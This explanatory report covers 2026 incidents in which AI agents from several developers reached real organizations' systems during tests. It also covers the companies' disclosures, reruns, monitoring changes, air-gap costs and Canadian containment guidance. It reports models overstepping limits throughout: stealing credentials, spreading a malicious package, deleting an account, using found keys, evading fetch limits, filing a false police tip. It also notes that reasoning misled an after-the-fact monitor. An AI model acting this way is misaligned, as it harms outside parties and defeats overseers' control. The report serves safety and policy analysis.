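OpenAI accepted in August that it could have reacted sooner. Its technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary says they "should have" done so.

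The company had already blocked ExploitGym and removed the package server from the test environment, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI also announced longer-term changes to isolation. It barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another system, and put two independent layers of network controls around them. Some tests can still use a service that supplies stored web content, so the new arrangement is stricter than the old one but looser than an air gap.

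OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This addresses the failures of 27 June and 19 July most directly, although it still depends on someone responding. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

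The alignment work aims to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for treating the problem as mostly routine and for including almost none of the reasoning by the models or OpenAI's employees. The complaint about the models is less fair to the summary, which quotes them more than a dozen times. But neither document explains why on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could continue, and stopping it then may have been the best chance to prevent the breach.

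### Calls for an independent investigation

The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover that decision either. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read came from those days, but the formal scope was longer.

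The agreed scope excluded the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's network, and the quality of the company's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their work gives good outside support for the account of how the agents behaved, but the public depends mainly on OpenAI for the account of the missed warnings.

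MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter led by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI. Other signatories included people from the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen and Palisade Research. The signatories asked the administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors and to examine whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms had been adequate.

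Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more conciliatory. He praised OpenAI's cooperation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but argued that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the draft to 13 July, before either company had disclosed the breach, so the bill was not originally a response to it.

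Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened a formal investigation on 10 September. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objected that the company had redacted important details from its report. He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October and requested internal documents, including some on company policies. The documents could cover the decisions that the METR and Redwood investigators had to leave aside.

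The same day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to both senators by pointing to the investigation and report the company had already completed, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley's inquiry was the most concrete result of the calls for an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had answered his questions by December, or whether the administration had acted on the policy groups' request.

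## The breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cyber tests for similar cases. It disclosed three breaches on 30 July and a fourth in September. Meta disclosed one on 5 August, and Google confirmed three on 18 September. All eight began in test environments that the firm Irregular had built, through internet connections left open by mistake. In late September, OpenAI and an outside research lab reported a different kind of incident, in which agents had misused government websites.

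### Anthropic

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude, the company's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. The usual safeguards against misuse were off, although the models had their normal safety training.

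Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had found the three breaches by the next. Of the 141,006 runs it examined, six had ended inside a real organization's systems:

- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs, could not reach or beat its assigned target and turned to a real company with nearly the same name. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognized that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
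- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.
- **An unreleased research model** lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

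Anthropic told Irregular and the three organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic judged the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were attacking a simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributed the breaches partly to biased reasoning, meaning the models read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and partly to recklessness.

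The assessment also made the Opus 4.7 breach look worse by revealing that the model had deleted a user's account. The July post had mentioned the stolen credentials and the database, but not the deletion.

The fourth breach happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target, then tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. It gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, changed settings there and read one person's personal information. Anthropic missed this run in its July search and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case that was as severe or worse.

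### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic tested this most thoroughly for Mythos 5. Its researchers took each output the model had seen during the breach and showed it, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the breach, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognize the real internet, but rarely did so while pursuing the flag.

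The researchers also edited what the model saw at points in the recorded run and restarted it from there. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the malicious package, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on about as often as before. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. These reruns started partway through a run that was already going wrong, so the model might misbehave less often from a fresh start.

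Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on permission than on realism. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A sentence in the original prompt might therefore have prevented the breach that had the most serious impact of those Anthropic reported in July.

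The research model's decision to stop became less reassuring when researchers reran the end of the transcript and the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had cited the decision as a reason for cautious optimism because this was the newest of the three models.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company-wide security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

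Anthropic paused its cyber tests and added a monitor. If an agent tries to leave its environment, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. Organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to allowing, by default, no outside connection except to the model itself, and to verifying this before every evaluation. They must also have the model look for ways out under close supervision, confirm that each challenge is solvable, and monitor runs live.

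Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. In the breaches, the claim was false and gave the models a reason to dismiss what they were seeing. Instructions don't always work either. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the permitted targets immediately before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

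Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behavior. It also found that a separate monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI found that such a monitor would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack, but that may not hold for a model that reasons its way to a false belief.

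### Meta

Meta disclosed far less. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta made its disclosure on 5 August, about its model Muse Spark 1.1, which was taking a capture-the-flag test. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

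Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* gives the best account of the harm, reporting from anonymous sources that the model had changed the company's internal systems. Meta declined to give more details, according to a WUWM radio report (2026), so it is impossible to tell whether the changes were trivial or whether the model had identified its target as real.

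Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. Meta said it was investigating. The senator's letter included questions about the faulty connection, Meta's own monitoring, and how Meta authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. The last two remain relevant even if Irregular was entirely responsible for the misconfiguration, because Meta supplied the model and chose the tester.

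### Google

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's capture-the-flag tests. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). As in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company.

Gemini used basic techniques and stopped once it identified the companies as real. It reportedly retrieved no information from their systems (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). If so, the harm was smaller than in Anthropic's cases. Anthropic's reruns are a reason not to assume that Gemini would stop as promptly another time.

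Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organizations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems weeks earlier.

In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accused Google of keeping the breaches quiet "for months". Four months passed between the tests and the confirmation, but Irregular said it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Unless Google found out sooner, it had known for a little under two months. Anthropic took a week from discovery to publication.

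It is less clear who was responsible for the open connection. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its partner, and Irregular told the *Journal* that Gemini should not have been able to get online. But a source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for the tests, which typically had internet access. If that is right, the companies were partly at fault for not specifying what they wanted.

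### OpenAI's agents on US government websites

OpenAI disclosed six further incidents on 16 September, along with a new process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incidents involved models hiding mistakes and making up data, so they concern alignment more than containment.

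OpenAI's next disclosure about containment came nine days later, on 25 September, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company said it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had done more than people had asked. Condon (2026), in an article of the same title, describes two. Agents looking for Department of Education data found developer keys and used them, though they gathered only public information. Others found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

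Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses as AI develops. This was its second pause in three months. The first lasted two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), although one large run stayed on hold longer. Because the incidents exposed no private data, the second pause suggests that OpenAI was worried more about the pattern of behavior than the damage.

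### Transluce and the Library and Archives Canada attempt

Transluce reported the Canadian case on 30 September in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) describes Transluce as a San Francisco lab that monitors AI activity.

The researchers had no access to any AI company's logs. They relied on public traces on urlquery.net, from which they had published an earlier dataset, and on Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. Arquivo.pt saves pages on request, and agents had used this feature to send requests to other websites and read the results, which left dated copies in the archive. Outsiders can check this evidence, but it covers only traffic that passed through these services and does not include the agents' reasoning.

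The archive had captured 899 requests to the Canadian institution's collection search on 28 May and 9 June. The agents were apparently looking for records of divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen requests contained rudimentary attacks, which appear to have failed. Canada said it had no indication that its systems were compromised, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

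Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, although the tactics and timing resemble activity they do attribute to the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* that OpenAI was reviewing the matter.

Transluce had stronger evidence for a failed attack on the Department of Education on 17 June. Agents made more than 200,000 requests to one of the department's sites that day, and over 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai". Anyone could have added such a tag, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were misusing the department's data that summer. It has not confirmed the attempted hack.

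Almost all the tagged requests matched a Google benchmark question about school counselors and race-related bullying, so the agents were probably taking a web research test, and nobody had asked them to hack anything. Anthropic had thought its models were unlikely to misbehave outside exercises that call for a cyberattack. The government cases suggest that some agents will also try crude attacks during ordinary research, at least when a score depends on finding an obscure fact.

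### The incidents compared

| Case | When it happened | How it became public | What the agents did | Did they bypass a sandbox? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, 9 September | Took over an outside machine and read one person's data | No, an open route existed |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Between April and July | Anthropic, 30 July | Took a company's user data and deleted an account | No, the connection was open |
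| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Between April and July | Anthropic, 30 July | Spread a malicious package to 15 systems and entered a company's database | Arguably, with credentials it found during the test |
| Anthropic, research model | Between April and July | Anthropic, 30 July | Broke into one company's systems | No, an open route existed |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Probably before late July | Press report and Meta's statement, 5 August | Broke into one company and reportedly changed its systems | No, according to Irregular |
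| Google, Gemini | May | Press report, then Google, 18 September | Broke into three companies, reportedly taking no information | No, the connection was open |
| Agents at the Department of Education | 17 June for the attempted hack | OpenAI and Transluce, 25 September | Used developer keys; a separate attack failed | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents and the SEC | Summer | OpenAI, 25 September | Reposted public information | Unclear |
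| Unattributed agents, Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, 30 September | Tried to hack the site and failed | Unclear |

### How well the letter describes the breaches

The scientists' letter describes models that "bypassed insufficiently sandboxed environments" and compromised outsiders' systems. The Hugging Face breach fully fits that description. In the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, the sandboxes were insufficient and the models did compromise outsiders' systems, but "bypassed" implies a barrier that was mostly absent. Anthropic says its models reached the internet by an open path, without needing to hack their way out.

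The Mythos 5 incident most closely matches the letter's wording. The model got online with credentials it discovered during the exercise, and Anthropic writes that it "quickly exited its intended environment". Anthropic's account leaves unclear whether the credentials were meant to keep the model in, and therefore whether this counts as bypassing a sandbox.

Commentators, like the scientists, described the breaches inconsistently. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* uses "escape" for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that the cause at Anthropic was not a model deciding to break out.

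A working air gap would have prevented all eight breaches at Irregular, and Anthropic agrees that its own would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But Anthropic and Irregular already thought these environments were offline. Telling them to disconnect would have changed nothing unless someone had also checked the connection, so for these cases the "high-assurance" part of the letter's first recommendation matters more than the "airgapping" part. Checking a connection is much easier than finding an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's agents used.

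The government incidents fit the letter's description poorly because the agents compromised no systems and their apparent task required the web, which an air gap would have blocked. The letter's separate rule for internet-connected models is more useful here. An agent looking up school statistics needs to read public pages, but it does not need permission to send hundreds of thousands of requests or use keys it happens to find.

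### Undisclosed incidents and missing totals

The eight breaches at three companies involved the same testing firm and apparently the same kind of fault, so they are limited evidence of a problem across the industry or of how often other testers leave a connection open. There may also be fewer than eight victims, because Anthropic and Google may have described the same one. Each reported a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, and neither named the company. Opus 4.7 also found accounts at the company Anthropic described that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left, although these could have come from Anthropic's own repeated runs.

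The companies also decided what to search for and what to publish. Anthropic looked for internet access and unauthorized entry, and reported the serious cases. It mentioned other sandbox misconfigurations its models had used, but did not say how many, because none had led to a compromise outside. Google confirmed its breaches only after a newspaper had reported them. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that agents had turned the site into a message board. A developer that has reported no breaches may have had none or may not have looked for them. Victims can't be relied on to reveal breaches, since at least two of Anthropic's had not noticed anything.

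Nobody has published a count of tests that went well, and the closest figure is Anthropic's total of 141,006 runs. In six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude reached a real organization's systems. The total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, so this rate does not measure how likely a model with an open connection is to attack someone. Anthropic's search also missed the January breach. AISI's figure of 10 problem runs in 122 comes from tests in which every agent had internet access, and it includes lesser misconduct, so the two rates are not comparable. Meta and Google gave no totals with their statements. Ranking the companies by the number of breaches they have disclosed would mostly penalize Anthropic for searching harder.

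## Anthropic's offline evaluations and what an air gap costs

On 9 October 2026, four days before the scientists published their letter, Anthropic announced that it was cutting live internet access for all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. The announcement accompanied *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), its report on cases in which Claude had misused real websites.

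### What Anthropic disconnected

Anthropic had already taken some of its riskiest cyber tests offline. It has now extended the measure to every internal evaluation, according to a statement quoted in Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). This goes further than the scientists' default in covering tests unrelated to hacking, but it leaves out the everyday work that Anthropic's staff and customers do with Claude. One of the newly disclosed cases arose during a researcher's statistics project, so offline evaluations might not have prevented it. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

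Several of the cases began with harmless tasks. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university-hosted tool for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file requested, used it to copy the script's own code, and then used a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 used link-shortening services to get around limits in their tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had set those limits to prevent attacks like the one on the university.

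In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model submitted a police tip form with an invented sighting. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and several other actions, but not submitting forms. Philadelphia's police flagged the tip as spam. The Hacker News also cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents filled out 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, none of which were processed.

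Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the breaches it had disclosed in July and September. The delay in finding them was more troubling. Claude sent the false tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. An agent's action on the open internet takes effect at once, so a monitor that finds it afterwards cannot prevent the harm, whereas a late discovery matters far less if the agent was offline.

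Anthropic will keep the tests offline until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", in the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes. Europa Press gives a stricter condition in its headline, that Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic had already built tools that blocked every case in its report when it tested them, so it evidently wanted more than success on known examples. Neither outlet mentions a numerical pass mark or an outside judge, so the decision is apparently Anthropic's. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

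The Hacker News reported that the cut-off would last "until further notice". It is unclear whether Anthropic had reconnected any of the tests by December 2026.

AISI has also stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With that access, Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 AISI runs.

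### What it takes to disconnect a frontier model

Anthropic's offline tests are probably not air-gapped in the engineers' sense. The practices that Anthropic published in August, and says it follows internally, allow a test environment one outside connection, to the model's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. The agent's commands run inside a sealed sandbox, while the model that writes them can run on the company's ordinary computing cluster. Testers keep the API keys, which work like passwords for this connection, outside the sandbox so that the agent cannot take them.

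A complete air gap would have to enclose the model as well, which is expensive. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory for the weights alone. That is several times the memory of a typical AI chip, so the model has to run on many linked chips, which a developer would normally share among customers, researchers and tests. Behind an air gap, the developer needs a separate cluster with its own copy of the weights, and those chips sit idle between tests.

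The testers also have to supply stored copies of whatever the agent would otherwise download. A programming agent may need thousands of software packages, their documentation and lists of known vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's July tests, the package server fetched packages from the internet instead, and the agents got out through it. Stored copies go out of date, and testers cannot foresee everything an agent will need. A missing package can make a task impossible, and Anthropic has observed that models given impossible tasks resort to unwanted strategies. Inside an air gap, a model would try those strategies on whatever systems it could still reach, including the developer's own.

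Simulated targets take more work. If a test involves breaking into a company, somebody has to build the company's websites, mail servers and employee accounts. Even the small Zero Energy network took AISI five months.

Files still have to cross the gap. Staff check incoming software for malicious code, then load it from a drive or through a device that physically passes data in only one direction. The transcripts have to come out, and there can be many. The runs in Anthropic's breaches each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In its wider search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, far more than people could read. A developer with an air gap would have to either run the reviewing model behind the air gap too or carry out raw transcripts that may contain working attack code.

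Engineers usually operate clusters remotely, which requires a network connection. With an air gap, they have to work on site, and the developer has to decide who may enter and what they may carry. Anthropic had already cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Live monitoring also becomes harder, because an alert cannot reach an engineer at home unless the developer leaves a one-way path out.

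### A cyber test moved offline

The test in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package shows what changes. Anthropic gave the model a fictional scenario, a target machine and a flag to retrieve, and the internet connection was open by mistake. To run a similar test offline under Anthropic's August practices, testers would do the following:

1. Build the target machines inside a hardened sandbox, with stored copies of the software the exercise calls for.
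2. Close every outside connection except the one to the model, and check before each evaluation that nothing else is reachable.
3. Have the model study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
4. Confirm that someone could solve the exercise with only what is inside.
5. List the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, and tell the model not to use the internet.
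6. Run the test with a monitor that knows these limits, alerts a person and ends the run if the agent breaks them.

Once online, Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. In a sealed sandbox, its first attempt to reach the internet would have failed. Outsiders would have been safe, and the testers would have learned that the model tried to get out. To learn how far it would go, they would have needed an imitation email provider, an imitation package registry and imitation victims. Testers can build these only for behavior they anticipate, and Anthropic had not anticipated this behavior.

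A model may also recognize that its environment is simulated. When Anthropic recreated the incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. A model might behave worse offline than online because nobody can get hurt, or better because it suspects a test.

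An offline test may also make a model's hacking skill look weaker than it is, because the model can't look things up or download new tools as a real attacker can. This error is dangerous if a developer uses the score to decide how strong the model's safeguards should be.

The time an air gap adds is hard to separate from the time taken by Anthropic's other changes. Anthropic's summer pause was brief for internal cyber tests but lasted several weeks for riskier training exercises, some of which were still awaiting manual review at the end of August. AISI took just over nine weeks from stopping its tests to announcing that it could resume most of them. Much of this was one-time work, but every new offline test needs its own simulated environment, and any missing file has to be transferred across the gap.

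Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. Dropping a public test makes it harder to compare Claude with other companies' models. It also deprives Anthropic of evidence about how its agents behave online, evidence that the scientists' rule for connected models requires. Anthropic learned about the false tip and the property map because its agents had been on the live web. Anthropic wrote in August that, for cyber tests that need the internet, it would work out with outside testers whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that exceeded its limits.

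### What an air gap does not stop

People can carry a model's work across the air gap. If an engineer uses an air-gapped model to repair software on a server that customers use, and the model leaves a security flaw in it, deliberately or by mistake, the air gap does not protect those customers from the flaw. Reviewing the code helps, but few organizations can examine every line of a large program closely.

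A configuration error can also leave a connection open without anyone knowing. The earliest breach Anthropic has found happened in January, but the company did not discover the open connections until late July. According to Anthropic, the three breaches it disclosed that month happened on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This separation protected the company well from its own tests but did not protect outsiders.

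An air gap also isolates only the copy of the weights inside it. A model on sale has other copies in the data centres that serve customers, and a thief might steal one. Anthropic considers theft of its weights and escapes by its models more acute risks now that it has developed Mythos. During its spring security drive, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes theft and escape harder without disconnecting the clusters completely.

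Isolation also doesn't change what a model attempts. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure one of several necessary layers, because Claude should behave well when the other layers fail.

### What "deploying" can mean

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* applies its air-gap default to organizations "developing, deploying, and testing" cyber-capable models. If "deploying" is taken literally, the default would end the online sale of these models. That could include most of the leading models, because the letter sets no threshold for what counts as cyber-capable. The scientists probably did not intend this. They never ask a company to withdraw a product, and their separate rule for internet-connected models would cover much less if the most capable ones were all offline.

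The term "air gap" makes more sense for an organization that runs a model on its own premises. A bank, for example, could install a model on a closed network and use it to check the bank's source code. The term also makes sense for a developer whose staff use a new model before its release. For a service sold online, the default could cover only the agent's tools. This would suit a customer who wants a program written, but not one who wants a flight booked, because booking requires internet access.

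Claude Fable 5 is on general sale with cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's August practices do not apply to customers who use it. Mythos 5 runs without those safeguards, and in August Anthropic was still developing practices for the partners who have access to it. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three breaches the company disclosed in July. If so, disconnecting Mythos 5 by default would prevent much more harm than disconnecting Fable 5.

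None of these interpretations helps with models whose weights are already public. Anyone may have copied the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Each organization that deploys a copy could keep it offline, but criminals would not. AISI found that the best downloadable model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber skill. If that gap holds and a developer keeps a new model offline for a year, attackers will be able to download a similarly skilled model for much of that year. A developer that has not yet published a model's weights can still contain the model first and decide about publication later.

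### Why defenders want access

Disconnecting the best models could leave defenders worse off, because defenders also rely on the models' hacking skills. An open letter made this argument in June 2026, before the scientists' letter, opposing US export-control directives on Anthropic's models because defenders needed the models. Anthropic says the government has since lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ending a weeks-long dispute (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

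The argument against export controls only partly applies to air gaps. Export controls deny a model to defenders in excluded countries. An air gap limits what the model can connect to, so a defender with enough computing power could still use it on a closed network. Only defenders who depend on an online service would lose access.

The industry letter of 27 August warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, which could soon put hospitals and technology firms at risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. It was published almost seven weeks before the scientists' letter, so it could not have been a reply, but its warning supports a case against disconnection. Attackers will soon have strong models, if only by downloading published ones. Defenders can stay ahead if they use better models to repair their systems first. Few hospitals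 could run a frontier model on their own computers, so they need an online service. If developers take their best models offline, hospitals will lose access to them while attackers keep using the models they have, and the months before the models return will use up the time in which defenders had the advantage.

Some of the signatories sell these models and have a commercial interest in keeping them online, but the argument is still serious. Hugging Face's experience in July partly supports it, because safeguards aimed at attackers also hindered its defenders. But the defenders managed by running GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so some defensive work evidently does not need an online service.

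How much defenders would lose therefore depends on the kind of work they do. A model on a closed network can search a company's source code for flaws or study the records of a past attack, because staff can copy the material in and carry the findings out. It cannot monitor a live network or probe the company's public website as an attacker would. Small organizations would lose the most, since they have neither the chips nor the staff to run a closed cluster.

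### How the letter's wording answers the objection

The scientists did not discuss defenders' needs, but they ask organizations to default to air gaps "initially", so defenders would lose connected models only for a time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long it lasts. The industry signatories thought organizations had only months to prepare, and an international body that does not yet exist is unlikely to agree on standards that fast. If every organization had to wait for those standards, defenders could easily be without connected models for all of those months. The default would work much better for defenders if each organization could reconnect a model for a particular use once it had good evidence of its own, as Anthropic plans to do with its evaluations.

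The separate rule for internet-connected models gives defenders more options because it lets a model stay online if its permissions match how well people can predict what it will do. A hospital's agent could, for example, read network logs and propose repairs, with a person approving each change. Canada's guidance on containing AI agents describes this kind of graded containment. The scientists do not explain how the rule fits with the air-gap default when a connected model is also cyber-capable. The most sensible interpretation is that the default comes first and the rule governs exceptions, which could include the hospital's agent.

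Defenders who need a model without safeguards are the hardest case, because that model is both the most useful for security work and the most dangerous if it goes wrong. They can do much of this work offline, such as looking for zero-days in their company's own products. A developer could reasonably offer them the unrestricted model on a closed network and sell everyone else a safeguarded version online. Security teams that have to test live systems would still need an exception, and someone would have to watch the agent closely enough to stop it.

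## Canada's guidance on containing AI agents

The scientists asked for standards that would give models more access than an air gap allows. Within two months, Canada's national AI safety institute had published advice on this problem. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes the advice as guidance on keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, and as "a playbook organizations can adapt to their own level of risk". According to Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, it aims to restrict what agents can access and to limit the damage if something goes wrong.

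### Authors and publisher

Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre, developed the guidance. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute published it, and Kervin reported it on 4 December 2026. The safety institute is a government body, led by the federal industry department, that funds outside researchers and advises developers, users and the public on the risks of advanced AI.

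Lie, who helped draft the letter, and Papernot, who signed it and co-leads the institute's research program, both work at the university. Some people who signed the letter therefore probably also helped write the guidance. The guidance is official advice, however, not a public appeal like the letter.

The institute's guidance is separate from the advice on agents that five countries' cyber agencies issued in May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a different federal body, co-wrote that advice and published it on its own site as *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). The May advice also favours graded containment, in which an agent's permissions depend on the risk, and shows how an organization might put this into practice.

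### How an organization judges its risk

The same model can be low-risk in one job and high-risk in another. A mistake does little harm when the model summarizes public reports for an employee who reads every summary, but when it pays invoices overnight, a mistake costs money before anyone notices.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal staff, warns that risk generally rises with autonomy and that systems of several agents can multiply that risk. Digital Watch notes that tools, outside data and memory make an agent more capable but also give attackers more to attack. CyberScoop reports that the five agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, so an organization also needs to ask whether it could undo an agent's mistakes.

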